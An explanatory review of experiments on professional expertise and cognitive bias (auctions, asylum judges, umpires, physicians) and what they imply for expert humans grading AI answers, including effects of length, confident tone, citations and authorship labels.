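The average losses are small enough that they could be due to bad luck, but both groups earned at least $5 less per auction than they would have by bidding as the theory recommends. With so few executives, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage over the students. The executives did worse in one respect, because they adjusted their bids less than the students did when the estimates became less precise, and their losses grew.

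Two students with previous experience then joined the executives to make groups of seven. With estimates accurate to within $12, the average loss rose from $0.57 to $1.98. The executives had correctly raised their bids a little, but not by enough. In some auctions the experimenters announced the highest cost estimate that any bidder had received. In theory this should have lowered the winning price by $1.60, but over 11 auctions the price rose by an average of $2.91. The bidders apparently learned from the announcement that they had been underestimating the cost.

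Lack of effort is not a convincing explanation. Someone who bid well could earn close to $100 in three hours, and the executives' bids followed their estimates closely. After hearing the instructions, one of them asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" The imaginary item had no overhead, but the question would be sensible on a real project, because a firm with idle staff can afford to bid lower than a busy one.

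The same people were successful in their industry, and Dyer and Kagel (1996) tried to explain how in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*. One reason is that experienced contractors have learned trade-specific ways of evaluating a project. Dyer and colleagues had already suggested that such rules of thumb keep bids high enough in the field but could not be applied to an abstract item in a laboratory. Another reason is that a firm that bids too low has ways out. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Wilhelm (2018), the regional president of a construction company, lists withdrawing the bid among the methods that contractors have used. Some firms also manage to renegotiate. Finally, costs differ between firms, so the lowest bidder may be the one that can do the job most cheaply.

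Only the rules of thumb are the executives' own skill. Being able to withdraw a bid protects a firm when its estimate is wrong, but it doesn't make the next estimate better. A good professional record can therefore overstate how accurate a person is without help. A lawyer whose colleagues always check memos before they reach the client might likewise make more mistakes than expected when grading AI answers alone.

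### A skill that transferred, up to a point

Harrison and List returned to the sportscard market to test whether dealers avoid the winner's curse, and whether they still do when bidding on something abstract. At a show in Tucson they ran laboratory auctions for an imaginary item worth $94.33, with dealers in some groups and ordinary visitors in others. Each bidder received an estimate of its value accurate to within $6 or $12. When all four members of a group had equally good information, dealers bid $2.23 less than visitors on average and allowed more for possible error in their estimates. They were also significantly less likely to bid so much that they could expect a loss.

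Here a professional skill did carry over to an artificial task. The dealers may have found the task easier than the construction executives did because they buy for a living and many had bid in similar auctions for unopened packs of cards. Participants in Tucson also did at least ten practice auctions, while the executives did one. Practice cannot explain the dealers' advantage over the visitors, who practised just as much, but it may have helped dealers see that the task resembled one they knew. Selection may again explain the result, since nobody assigned people at random to become dealers.

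Dealers at a card show usually know more than their customers, but the experimenters then put some dealers at a disadvantage. In some auctions, one bidder knew the item's exact value, and the others, including some dealers, knew that this person was among them. Dealers were 24 percentage points more likely to bid too much as less informed bidders than in auctions where all bidders were equally informed.

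This result is weaker than it looks. Harrison and List found no significant change in how many dollars the dealers overbid. They also applied a stricter standard in the unequal auctions. With four bidders, a less informed participant had to bid below the estimate by 69% of the possible error to break even, compared with 60% when everyone had equal information. A dealer who bid the same way in both would therefore have exceeded the break-even bid more often in the unequal auctions. Even when less informed, dealers overbid less often than visitors did. They seem to have lost part of their advantage in the unfamiliar role, but not all of it.

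A skill learned in the laboratory can also fail when the task changes slightly. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describe bidders who had learned over several sessions to make a profit against three rivals. When the same people faced five or six rivals, they lost money again. They had found by trial and error roughly how much to lower their bids, without understanding why the amount depends on the number of bidders. Some of the improvement among experienced bidders came from selection rather than learning, because the most aggressive bidders and those who went bankrupt were less likely to return.

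Experience with one kind of auction can help with another, but not always in both directions. Kagel and Levin report that people who had practised in sealed-bid auctions did better in open auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. They had learned to bid cautiously, which is right in both. People who had practised in open auctions gained nothing when they moved to sealed bids. They had learned to watch when their rivals dropped out, which bidders can't see in a sealed auction.

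### When professional habits mislead

Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that gave the same economic task to professionals and to students. In nine of them, the two groups responded similarly. Where they differed, the professionals were more often further from the theoretical prediction than closer to it. He thinks differences often arise because professionals respond to features of their own work that are missing from the experiment, and he doubts that the professionals were further from the prediction because they were less sophisticated.

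A 1985 experiment by the economist Penny Burns shows how this happens. She had nine experienced wool buyers and nine students act as buyers in an auction that resembled the wool market, except that every unit for sale was identical. Prices fell sharply during each session, so buyers could make more money by waiting. The students learned this within days and made much more than the professionals. Seven of the nine wool buyers told Burns they had not noticed that prices were falling. Real wool varies in quality, so a lower price later in the day may only mean that the wool is worse, and the buyers were used to ignoring such changes.

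Each group had only nine people, and the two groups had unusual and different reasons to do well. The students had to write an essay about the experiment for 10% of their course mark, and Burns told the wool buyers that she would reveal who had traded best. The difference in earnings might therefore partly reflect motivation. The interviews are more informative because they connect the error to a habit that makes sense in the wool trade.

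An expert grader could misapply a habit in the same way. In a law firm, a carefully written memo probably means its author also researched carefully, so a partner who trusts such memos more will often be right. But a language model can write equally careful prose based on a case that does not exist. The partner's habit would then cause a bias that a layperson might not share.

Professionals sometimes move further from the right answer as they practise a new task. Fréchette cites a study by Klaus Abbink and Bettina Rockenbach in which bank employees and students priced options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. With experience, the students came closer to the theoretical prices, while the bank employees moved further away. Another study, by Jonathan Alevy and colleagues, had students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade infer the state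 of the world from private information and other people's choices. The students judged differently when the task involved losses instead of gains, but the traders did not. However, the traders followed Bayes' rule slightly less closely than the students did, so professional experience seems to have helped with only one of the two biases.

Experienced people can do better at an unfamiliar task when it looks more like their job. David Cooper and colleagues had managers from the Chinese textile industry and students play a game about production targets, in which a factory that revealed how productive it was would get a tougher target next time. Some sessions used neutral terms in the instructions, and others referred to firms and to easy and tough contracts. The realistic wording clearly improved the managers' decisions when they played the planners who set the targets. It helped students in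 that role only when the stakes were low. The managers evidently had relevant knowledge that they didn't think to use when the wording was neutral.

Research on expertise supports the same conclusion. In the classic experiments that Kagel and Levin describe, chess experts who looked briefly at a position from a real game remembered far more of the pieces than novices did, because they remembered familiar groups, such as a castled king or a chain of pawns, as units. When the pieces stood in random positions, the experts remembered no more than the novices. The experts did not have better memories in general, and most experts presumably don't have better judgement outside the situations they have practised on. A programmer who has spent ten years reviewing colleagues' code knows the mistakes they make, and this will help with AI-written code to the extent that a model makes the same ones.

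### Biases that remain in a professional's own field

Professionals can show bias even on familiar tasks. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, ran 116 experimental markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. The professionals' markets priced assets more efficiently than the students', but they still produced bubbles when traders had a lot of money or more flowed in during trading. This is firmer evidence than the studies of five executives or nine wool buyers because it comes from several hundred participants.

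List and Michael Haigh found a bias that was stronger in professionals than in students. People who check their investments too often tend to avoid good gambles, because they see every small loss and losses affect them more than gains do. Traders on the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade showed this pattern more strongly than students did. This suggests that trading does not cure people of overweighting losses in general, even though the active traders at the sportscard shows had become more willing to part with what they owned.

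Golf is the clearest case because it involves no artificial task. Fréchette cites research by Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer on players on the PGA Tour, the main professional circuit in the United States. Par is the number of strokes a good player is expected to need for a hole, but only the total across all holes decides the tournament, so a putt is worth the same whether it achieves par or beats it. Even the best players putted more accurately when trying to avoid a score worse than par than when trying to beat it. These golfers have practised the same shot for most of their lives, they play for large prizes, and they see within seconds whether the ball has gone in.

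## What must a job provide for experience to correct bias, and does grading AI provide it?

Professional golfers cannot see their bias in any single putt, because it appears only when someone compares many putts for par with similar putts to beat par. Experience can correct an error only if the job reveals the error. Psychologists have worked out what a job must provide to do this, mostly by asking when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

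### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to explore a disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and were surprised to find that they agreed about most things. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of one course of action, ran through it in their minds and carried it out if it seemed to work. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do, but figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

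They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory that supplies the answer. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified signs they had been relying on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

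Skill of this kind depends on two conditions. First, cues must have a stable relationship with what happens later. Sick infants presumably do look different from healthy ones, but a share price would already reflect any public information that could predict it, so a trader has no such cues to learn. The relationship need not be certain. Good poker players lose many hands, but better play still wins more often. Second, people must have a chance to learn the cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

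Most professionals meet these conditions in only some parts of their work. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. He found both among nurses, physicians and auditors. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Professionals can't easily tell where their own skill ends, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. A physician's licence and confidence are therefore weak evidence that she can judge a particular kind of AI answer.

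The two conditions apply to intuition, which a grader doesn't have to rely on when looking up a dose or running a program. But no grader checks every sentence, and graders usually choose which ones to check based on their impression of the answer.

### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be prompt and clear and still mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could, by feeling patients' tongues. He was invariably right because he carried the infection from one patient to the next on his hands, and each new case must have made him surer of his method.

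Robin Hogarth, who also co-wrote the review of 74 pay experiments, calls such an environment wicked. The cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they will later judge, so more experience of the same sort may not help. In a kind environment, any differences are due to chance. Hogarth and his co-authors give the example of a personnel manager who hires people by their test scores and never finds out how the low scorers would have performed. If the firm gives its hires excellent mentors, they will do well partly for that reason, and the test will look better than it is. If the local university lowers its admission standards without her noticing, what she learned from earlier graduates may no longer hold.

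Graders can face each of these problems. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating AI judges, had people review records of AI agents at work, but only the points that an AI judge had flagged as errors. This saves labour, but it hides the errors that the judge missed. Suppose that 100 steps contain 20 errors, and that the judge flags 15 steps, 12 of them correctly. The reviewers can learn to recognise the 3 false alarms, but they will never see the other 8 errors. After a year, they might be very good at rejecting false alarms without having become any better at finding errors.

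The typhoid doctor's problem arises when graders' own opinions determine the correct answer. *EduPanel* (2026) had 12 experts rate teaching videos, and a researcher set the reference scores after reviewing the experts' ratings, their discussion and an AI judge's commentary. Because the commentary might have influenced those scores, the study also used an average of the ratings the experts gave before seeing any AI output. This average excludes the AI's influence but keeps any bias the experts share. If graders received such scores as feedback, they would learn to predict the panel, and a grader who alone noticed a real fault would learn to overlook it.

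The law partner who trusts carefully written memos is in the same position as the manager whose graduates have changed, because nothing in the partner's experience shows whether a model's carefully written memos can be trusted.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for one bias in three groups of professionals. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance produces fewer streaks than it really does, so that after several heads a tail seems due. Someone who decides one case after another may similarly feel, after approving one, that the next probably deserves refusal. If cases arrive in an order unrelated to their merits, the previous decision should not help to predict the current one. This can be tested by estimating

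current decision = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls

where 1 stands for a yes and 0 for a no. A negative β₁ means that a yes makes another yes less likely.

Chen and colleagues used a different method for each of the three groups to rule out real patterns in the cases. US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival. The researchers also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum. In an experiment, loan officers from Indian banks saw old loan applications in random order. Baseball umpires call a pitch a strike or a ball when the batter doesn't swing. Cameras had recorded where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

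| Group | Change in the chance of a yes after a previous yes | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges (150,357 decisions) | −0.5 points | −3.3 points for similar cases on the same day, among judges who don't grant or refuse nearly everything |
| Loan officers earning money for every approval | −8 points | −23 points among officers who approve 30% to 70% of loans |
| Umpires (about 1.5 million calls) | −0.9 points | −1.5 points when the two calls were on consecutive pitches |

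If a is the share of yes decisions, the chance of a yes is too low by |β₁|(1 − a) after a yes and too high by |β₁|a after a no. Weighting these errors by how often each occurs gives the share of decisions reversed by the sequence of cases, 2|β₁|a(1 − a). By this formula, the sequence reversed about 1.6% of asylum decisions in the group with the larger effect and 9% of decisions by loan officers with moderate approval rates.

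Experience reduced the effect. It was stronger among judges with less than eight years on the bench, the median, than among the others. It also weakened as individual judges gained experience, so the difference isn't just due to more biased judges leaving. Older and more experienced loan officers were also less affected. The analysis of umpires used accuracy instead of years of service, and the more accurate umpires were less affected.

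The improvement among judges is a little surprising on Kahneman and Klein's account, because an asylum judge presumably seldom learns whether the people she refused were in danger. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require such feedback. Experienced judges may expect streaks to end as much as anyone does, but rely less on that expectation because they read each case better, or believe they do. The baseball results fit this explanation, since the effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. If this is right, experience reduces the bias's influence without correcting the bias itself, and an expert grader could still show it when an answer is hard to assess.

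The loan experiment also randomly varied how loan officers were paid. The weakest scheme paid 20 rupees for every approved loan, good or bad, and nothing for a refusal. A stronger one paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for any refusal. The strongest paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and deducted 100 for approving a bad one. Under the two stronger schemes, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero among all loan officers, and among those with moderate approval rates it fell from 23 points to about 5.

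Incentives did far better here than in the Nairobi experiment, but the comparison was also more favourable, because the weakest scheme rewarded officers for approving everything instead of paying them a flat rate. The experiment shows that paying for accuracy is better than paying for approvals, but it doesn't show that a bonus improves on an hourly wage. The task may also matter. The officers had a file to read and some idea of how to read it, and those who spent longer on a file showed less bias, so extra effort was useful. Even so, they classified only about 65% of the loans correctly. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should make these decisions, because so few loans default that people struggle to identify the ones that will.

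The loan experiment could have produced the effect without any bias, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. An officer who guessed this would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. But officers with more to gain from accuracy should then have alternated more, and they alternated less. Chen and colleagues cannot rule out a different bias, in which a good case makes the next one look worse by comparison. Either bias could affect graders who work through a queue of AI answers. The error becomes a shared bias if all the graders see the answers in the same order, but it mostly averages out if each sees a different random order.

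### Managers, investors, doctors and courts

*The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) reviewed 79 articles on management, finance, medicine and law and found evidence of bias in all four fields. Overconfidence recurred most often. In 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011, senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, predicted the US stock market's return over the next year and gave a range they were 80% sure would contain it. Only 36.3% of the ranges contained the actual return. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas a range covering the middle 80% of past returns would have been 42.2 points wide. Even though the market is hard to predict, the executives could have looked up how much returns had varied and given wider ranges.

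Judges' decisions showed anchoring. In one study, federal magistrate judges read about a serious injury and said how much compensation they would award. Some first ruled on whether the claim met the court's minimum of $75,000, which it plainly did. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. In another study, criminal trial judges gave an average sentence of about 24 months when the prosecutor asked for 34, and about 18 months when the prosecutor asked for 12. More experienced judges were no less affected. A prosecutor's request might contain relevant information, but related research found that a number from a throw of dice also influenced sentences.

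The medical evidence is mixed. Berthet cites a 2015 review of 213 studies, which found that 68% of them confirmed a bias in their participants, but only a third looked at medical staff. Researchers can also find too many biases when they search for them in past mistakes. When 37 physicians read case histories and listed the biases they saw, they listed about twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong.

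Berthet warns that much of the research in medicine and law consists of vignette studies, in which professionals respond to short written cases. About 90% of judges fail the Wason card task, but that doesn't show that they weigh evidence badly in court, where they hear witnesses and opposing lawyers and have more time. Financial research more often uses trading records, which Berthet considers stronger evidence. But most of it concerns private investors, and institutional investors seem less biased. Averages also hide differences between people. In one study, about 20% of investors did not show the usual tendency to sell winning shares too soon and keep losing ones, or showed the opposite.

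The objection to vignettes is weaker when applied to experts grading AI. Grading is arguably closer to a vignette study than to the expert's own profession, because a grader also reads a short text about someone she will never meet, decides in minutes and has no opposing lawyer to correct her.

### Six kinds of AI grading

The table below applies the conditions to six grading jobs. Its entries are inferences from how the work is done, not measurements.

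| What the expert grades | Does the grader learn the truth? | How soon? | Do cues learned on human work still predict quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Seconds to minutes | Partly. Familiar mistakes still count, but tidy code is weaker evidence of care |
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Yes, for the formal statement | Usually minutes to hours | Hardly needed for correctness, but needed to judge whether the statement is the intended one |
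| Medical answers | Sometimes, from reference works; rarely from a patient's outcome | Minutes for a fact, weeks to years for an outcome | Dangerous doses stay dangerous, but a thorough and cautious style is less reassuring |
| Mental-health advice | Almost never | Months or years, if at all | Doubtful. Warm wording costs a model nothing |
| Literary writing | There may be no single truth to learn | Readers react quickly, but reputations take years | Partly, because style is itself part of the quality. Originality is harder to judge from one text |
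| Safety research proposals | Only if someone carries out the project | Months to years | Unknown. Command of the literature may no longer indicate good judgement |

Programmers and mathematicians get the best feedback, but only on what automatic checks cover. A program can pass every test and still contain a security hole that nobody tested for. Specialist knowledge alone may not catch what these checks miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked revised AI answers across many subjects. They marked some examples as unfamiliar and reported that they could not rule out that the revisions had introduced new faults.

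A physician in a clinic learns from fairly good feedback, because she gets test results and sees some patients again. When she applies that knowledge to grading AI answers, she usually sees only text and gets very little feedback. Mental health clinicians may not have learned the right cues even in their original jobs. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, and Kahneman and Klein note that psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones. A therapist can see at once that a remark has comforted someone, but may never learn whether it helped. As a grader, she might well overrate comforting advice.

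People who grade research proposals have the same problem as the personnel manager. If a laboratory funds only the proposals its graders like, nobody finds out whether the rejected ones would have worked. Even funded projects provide ambiguous feedback, because a good idea can fail through poor execution.

Prompt feedback on single answers might still not reveal a bias. Suppose a grader approves 20% of wrong answers that are polished and 10% of wrong answers that are plain. With n wrong answers of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

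√[(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/n] = 0.5/√n

For the difference of 10 percentage points to be twice its standard error, n must be 100. The grader would need to find out about 200 wrong answers and record which were polished. A programmer with a good set of tests could do that within weeks. A physician who found out about one wrong answer a week would need almost four years, and developers would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

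Some hired annotators get regular feedback, though not necessarily about the truth. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote and reviewed conversations for testing AI systems at IBM. One group worked for IBM and dealt directly with the researchers. The other worked for an outside service and received all instructions and comments through an intermediary. The IBM group produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. It was also paid by the hour while the other group was paid per task, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The annotators were mainly creating conversations, which is a different skill from grading answers.

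The researchers who gave the feedback also set the standard for a good conversation. A client like this can correct an annotator who misses a factual error, but only if the client knows the facts. If the client overrates polished answers, the annotators will learn to do the same.

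## Are expert graders swayed by length, confidence, citations or the author's name?

Most experiments on surface features and authorship have used crowdworkers or ordinary readers. Fewer studies have looked at better-qualified graders, and they suggest that these graders catch more errors than crowdworkers do but don't always check what they could.

### Planted errors and shorter answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions, such as how to deal with stress, in six ways. One answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. Minor errors included invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were hard to miss, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The other two answers imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other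 with bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50, and the researchers corrected by hand any answer that did not fit its description.

Graders saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. A pool of 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 pairs, and 20 people whom the study calls experts judged 200 of them. These experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but had no professional training in the subject, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge.

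Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one version's rating is D points above another's, it should win a share of their comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a tie counting as half a win.

| Version | Length | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct | 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
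| One minor error | 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor errors | 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major errors | 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Bad grammar | 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The experts were much better than the crowd at catching serious errors. Based on their ratings, a correct answer would beat one with major errors 83% of the time, compared with 59% for the crowd. But shortening a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered the experts' rating about as much as adding three minor errors.

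The experts cared more about length than the crowd did on some measures but not on others. Wu and Aji conclude from the graders' overall choices that the experts had the weakest preference for longer answers. But in their Elo ratings, halving an answer's length lowered its rating more with the experts (154 points on average) than with the crowd (93). When graders rated helpfulness separately, the experts put the longer correct answer 229 points above the shorter one, compared with 62 points for the crowd. These differences are rough estimates, because each version appeared in only about 33 of the comparisons that the experts judged overall.

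Preferring a longer answer is not necessarily a mistake, because it may well be more helpful. Accuracy ratings are a better test of bias, because neither of the two correct versions contained an error. Yet the experts rated the longer one 140 points higher for accuracy, and the crowd rated it 93 points higher. Perhaps the longer answers gave reasons that made their claims easier to believe.

### Confident wording

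Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound cautious or assertive, but their experiment is mainly evidence about crowdworkers. The graders who looked for errors earned a flat £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the study was more than £13 an hour. The researchers told these graders to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The table compares the graders' verdicts with the researchers' checks of a sample and leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

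| Tone the model was told to adopt | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked cautious answers wrong at 57% of the researchers' rate, but assertive answers at only 9% of it. The researchers checked about 60 answers of each kind, so their percentages are imprecise. Still, the crowd marked 2.2% of assertive answers wrong. If it had been as thorough with these as with cautious answers, only about 4% of them would be wrong, and the researchers found six times as many.

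Complex language did not have the same effect. The crowd marked 4.4% of answers as wrong when the hidden instruction asked for long words and technical terms, and 5.1% when it asked for language suited to a child. The researchers also found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers, so the crowd does not seem to have trusted complex language too much.

Hosking and colleagues call their own annotations "expert", but they knew what the experiment was about, so the study can't show how hired specialists would react to a confident tone. It does show that people who look carefully can find errors in assertive prose. For specialists, the risk is probably that a confident tone affects what they choose to check. A physician who checks a dose will not be misled by the sentence around it, but she may not check if the sentence is worded confidently enough. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained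 graders with an incentive to be accurate would do better, though they did not test this.

### Citations that experts could open

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied graders much closer to the subject. They analysed two existing collections in which people had compared pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, 102 researchers made 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models. In ResearchQA, 31 PhD-level annotators made 169 comparisons, all between the same two models. Both groups could open the sources the answers cited.

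The analysis estimates how the chance of preferring answer A changes when A has more of some feature than B, while the other measured features stay the same. One feature is the number of citations. Another is their variety, which the study measures with entropy:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a variety of 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2. The table shows the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when the difference between the answers grows by one standard deviation.

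| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations in the text that do not match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2, not significant | +21.4 |
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | Not significant |

More citations did not always make these experts like an answer more. When two answers had the same variety of sources, the experts preferred the one with fewer citations. The extra citations in the other answer mostly repeated the same sources. The experts also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, which is sensible because such citations may be fabricated.

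The results on length are harder to interpret. ResearchQA compares only two models, so if one usually wrote longer answers, anything else the experts liked about it would look like a preference for length. SciArena covers many models, and the analysis adjusts for each model's overall performance, so its finding of no significant length effect is more trustworthy. Hou and colleagues suspect that differences between the annotators and in how each dataset was collected also contributed to the differing results. They stress that all of these results are correlations.

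Experts who can open a source may still not do so. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) had five physicians at an Israeli hospital rate AI answers about difficult cases from their own practice. The researchers then searched for every paper the answers cited. Of the citations from OpenAI's o1 model, 65% did not exist, but this did not lower the physicians' satisfaction. OpenEvidence, a tool built for medicine, produced no invented citations, but this did not raise their satisfaction. Across all the answers, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality.

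The physicians may have judged the advice and ignored the references, which would be reasonable for someone who knows the field. But they were also asked whether the report was reliable for complex medical questions, and invented sources at least make a report harder to rely on. The contrast with ResearchQA may be due to the effort involved, since graders can see on the page that a citation has no entry in the reference list but have to search for a paper to find out that it doesn't exist.

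### The halo effect

A good or bad overall impression of something often influences how people judge its separate qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It can defeat the purpose of scoring each quality separately.

Hosking and colleagues showed graders answers that belonged to a different question. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to contain a false statement or contradict themselves than other answers from the same model. Graders still marked them as false and self-contradictory more often than other answers, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that graders formed a poor first impression and then assumed the answers had other faults.

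Narayanan looked for the same effect in SummEval, where experts and crowdworkers scored news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. If graders had given each summary the same score on all four qualities, the scores would correlate perfectly. The average correlation between qualities was 0.543 for the crowdworkers and 0.438 for the experts. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in one quality that another accounts for, which is roughly 29% among the crowdworkers and 19% among the experts.

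The experts evidently distinguished between the qualities somewhat more, but a halo effect didn't necessarily produce all of the remaining correlation. A system that writes coherent summaries probably also writes relevant ones, so even unbiased scores would correlate to some extent, and nobody knows how much. The difference between the panels may not be due to expertise, because the experts rated a second time, which could have made them think harder about each quality.

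Narayanan considers the crowd's halo effect mild, and far too small to explain why crowdworkers and experts disagreed so completely. If the crowdworkers had merely applied one sound overall impression to all four qualities, their overall scores should have resembled the experts', but the correlation was only 0.068. The crowd's ratings also had little to do with summary length, correlating with it at 0.087 or less.

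Length does not explain the experts' ratings either. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 26.5% of the variance in the ratings, and for 26.1% after Narayanan adjusted for length, even though some systems wrote much longer summaries than others. This is reassuring evidence about experts, at least when the text is short and they have the source article in front of them.

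### Telling physicians who wrote the answer

A source label tells the grader whether a person or an AI produced the output. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 medical questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Three physicians rated both sets of answers knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each one, while six other physicians from the same institutions rated them without being told.

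The physicians who did not know the source rated the AI and doctors' answers about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness. Those who knew it rated the AI answers significantly lower on all three. The gap in ratings between AI and doctors' answers differed significantly between the two groups of physicians for accuracy and completeness.

With so few physicians, this is weaker evidence than it seems. The study does not describe assigning them to the two groups at random. Three physicians who happened to dislike GPT-3's answers more than their colleagues did could produce the pattern. Strictness alone would not, because it would lower the doctors' scores too. The statistical tests compare 150 answers, so they help rule out a fluke in the choice of answers but not in the choice of physicians. The three had also rated the AI answers earlier, when their job was to sort accurate answers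 from inaccurate ones, and may have read them more critically than the doctors' answers, which they rated later.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues found no such difference. In the first stage of their study, the five physicians themselves put 25 cases to three AI tools and rated the answers, knowing the source. In the second stage, they submitted 25 new cases and received four answers to each, three from the AI tools and one from a human researcher, all in the same layout, style and length. The median rating for the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

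The cases and the way the physicians worked changed along with the label, so this comparison does not isolate the label's effect. In the first stage, the physicians could ask up to ten questions and stop when satisfied. If that made the answers more useful, it could have hidden a penalty for knowing that they came from an AI. The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if ratings had a standard deviation of 1, but their calculation did not account for the same five people giving all the ratings. The study could easily have missed a label effect of a quarter of a point.

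The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to. Expectations of AI may also have changed between them. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, and their physicians had rated 44% of its answers low in accuracy, so those who knew the source had some reason to be wary. Neither study describes a bonus for accuracy, and Ben Shitrit and colleagues don't mention paying the physicians.

### The same text under different names

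To isolate the effect of a label, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled medical answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, and asked 100 members of the public to rate them. The labels made little difference to most ratings. Readers did trust accurate AI answers more when the label credited a doctor, but the label had no significant effect on their trust in inaccurate ones.

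Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a clearer effect in literature. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write a version in 30 of the styles, and readers chose which of the two versions better matched each style. The 556 readers came from Prolific and earned a flat $4.50 for about 17 minutes. These readers were not literary experts, though 59% read every day.

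| What the readers saw | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's text |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the names caused the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels. That difference would change the result in about one comparison in seven. But the human label gave the names of Queneau and his translator, while the other label identified the text as generated by GPT-4. Some readers may therefore have favoured a published author rather than a human one. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on AI judges, which remained biased, so it is unknown how much Queneau's name influenced the human readers.

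Results for one style, the lipogram, suggest that a label has less influence when graders can easily check whether a text follows the rules. A lipogram avoids a particular letter, in this case "e", but GPT-4's version contained nine of them. Only 6 of 33 readers chose it when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 12 of 31 when it was correctly labelled. With so few readers, this difference could be due to chance, but most readers did not choose the flawed text even when it carried the human label.

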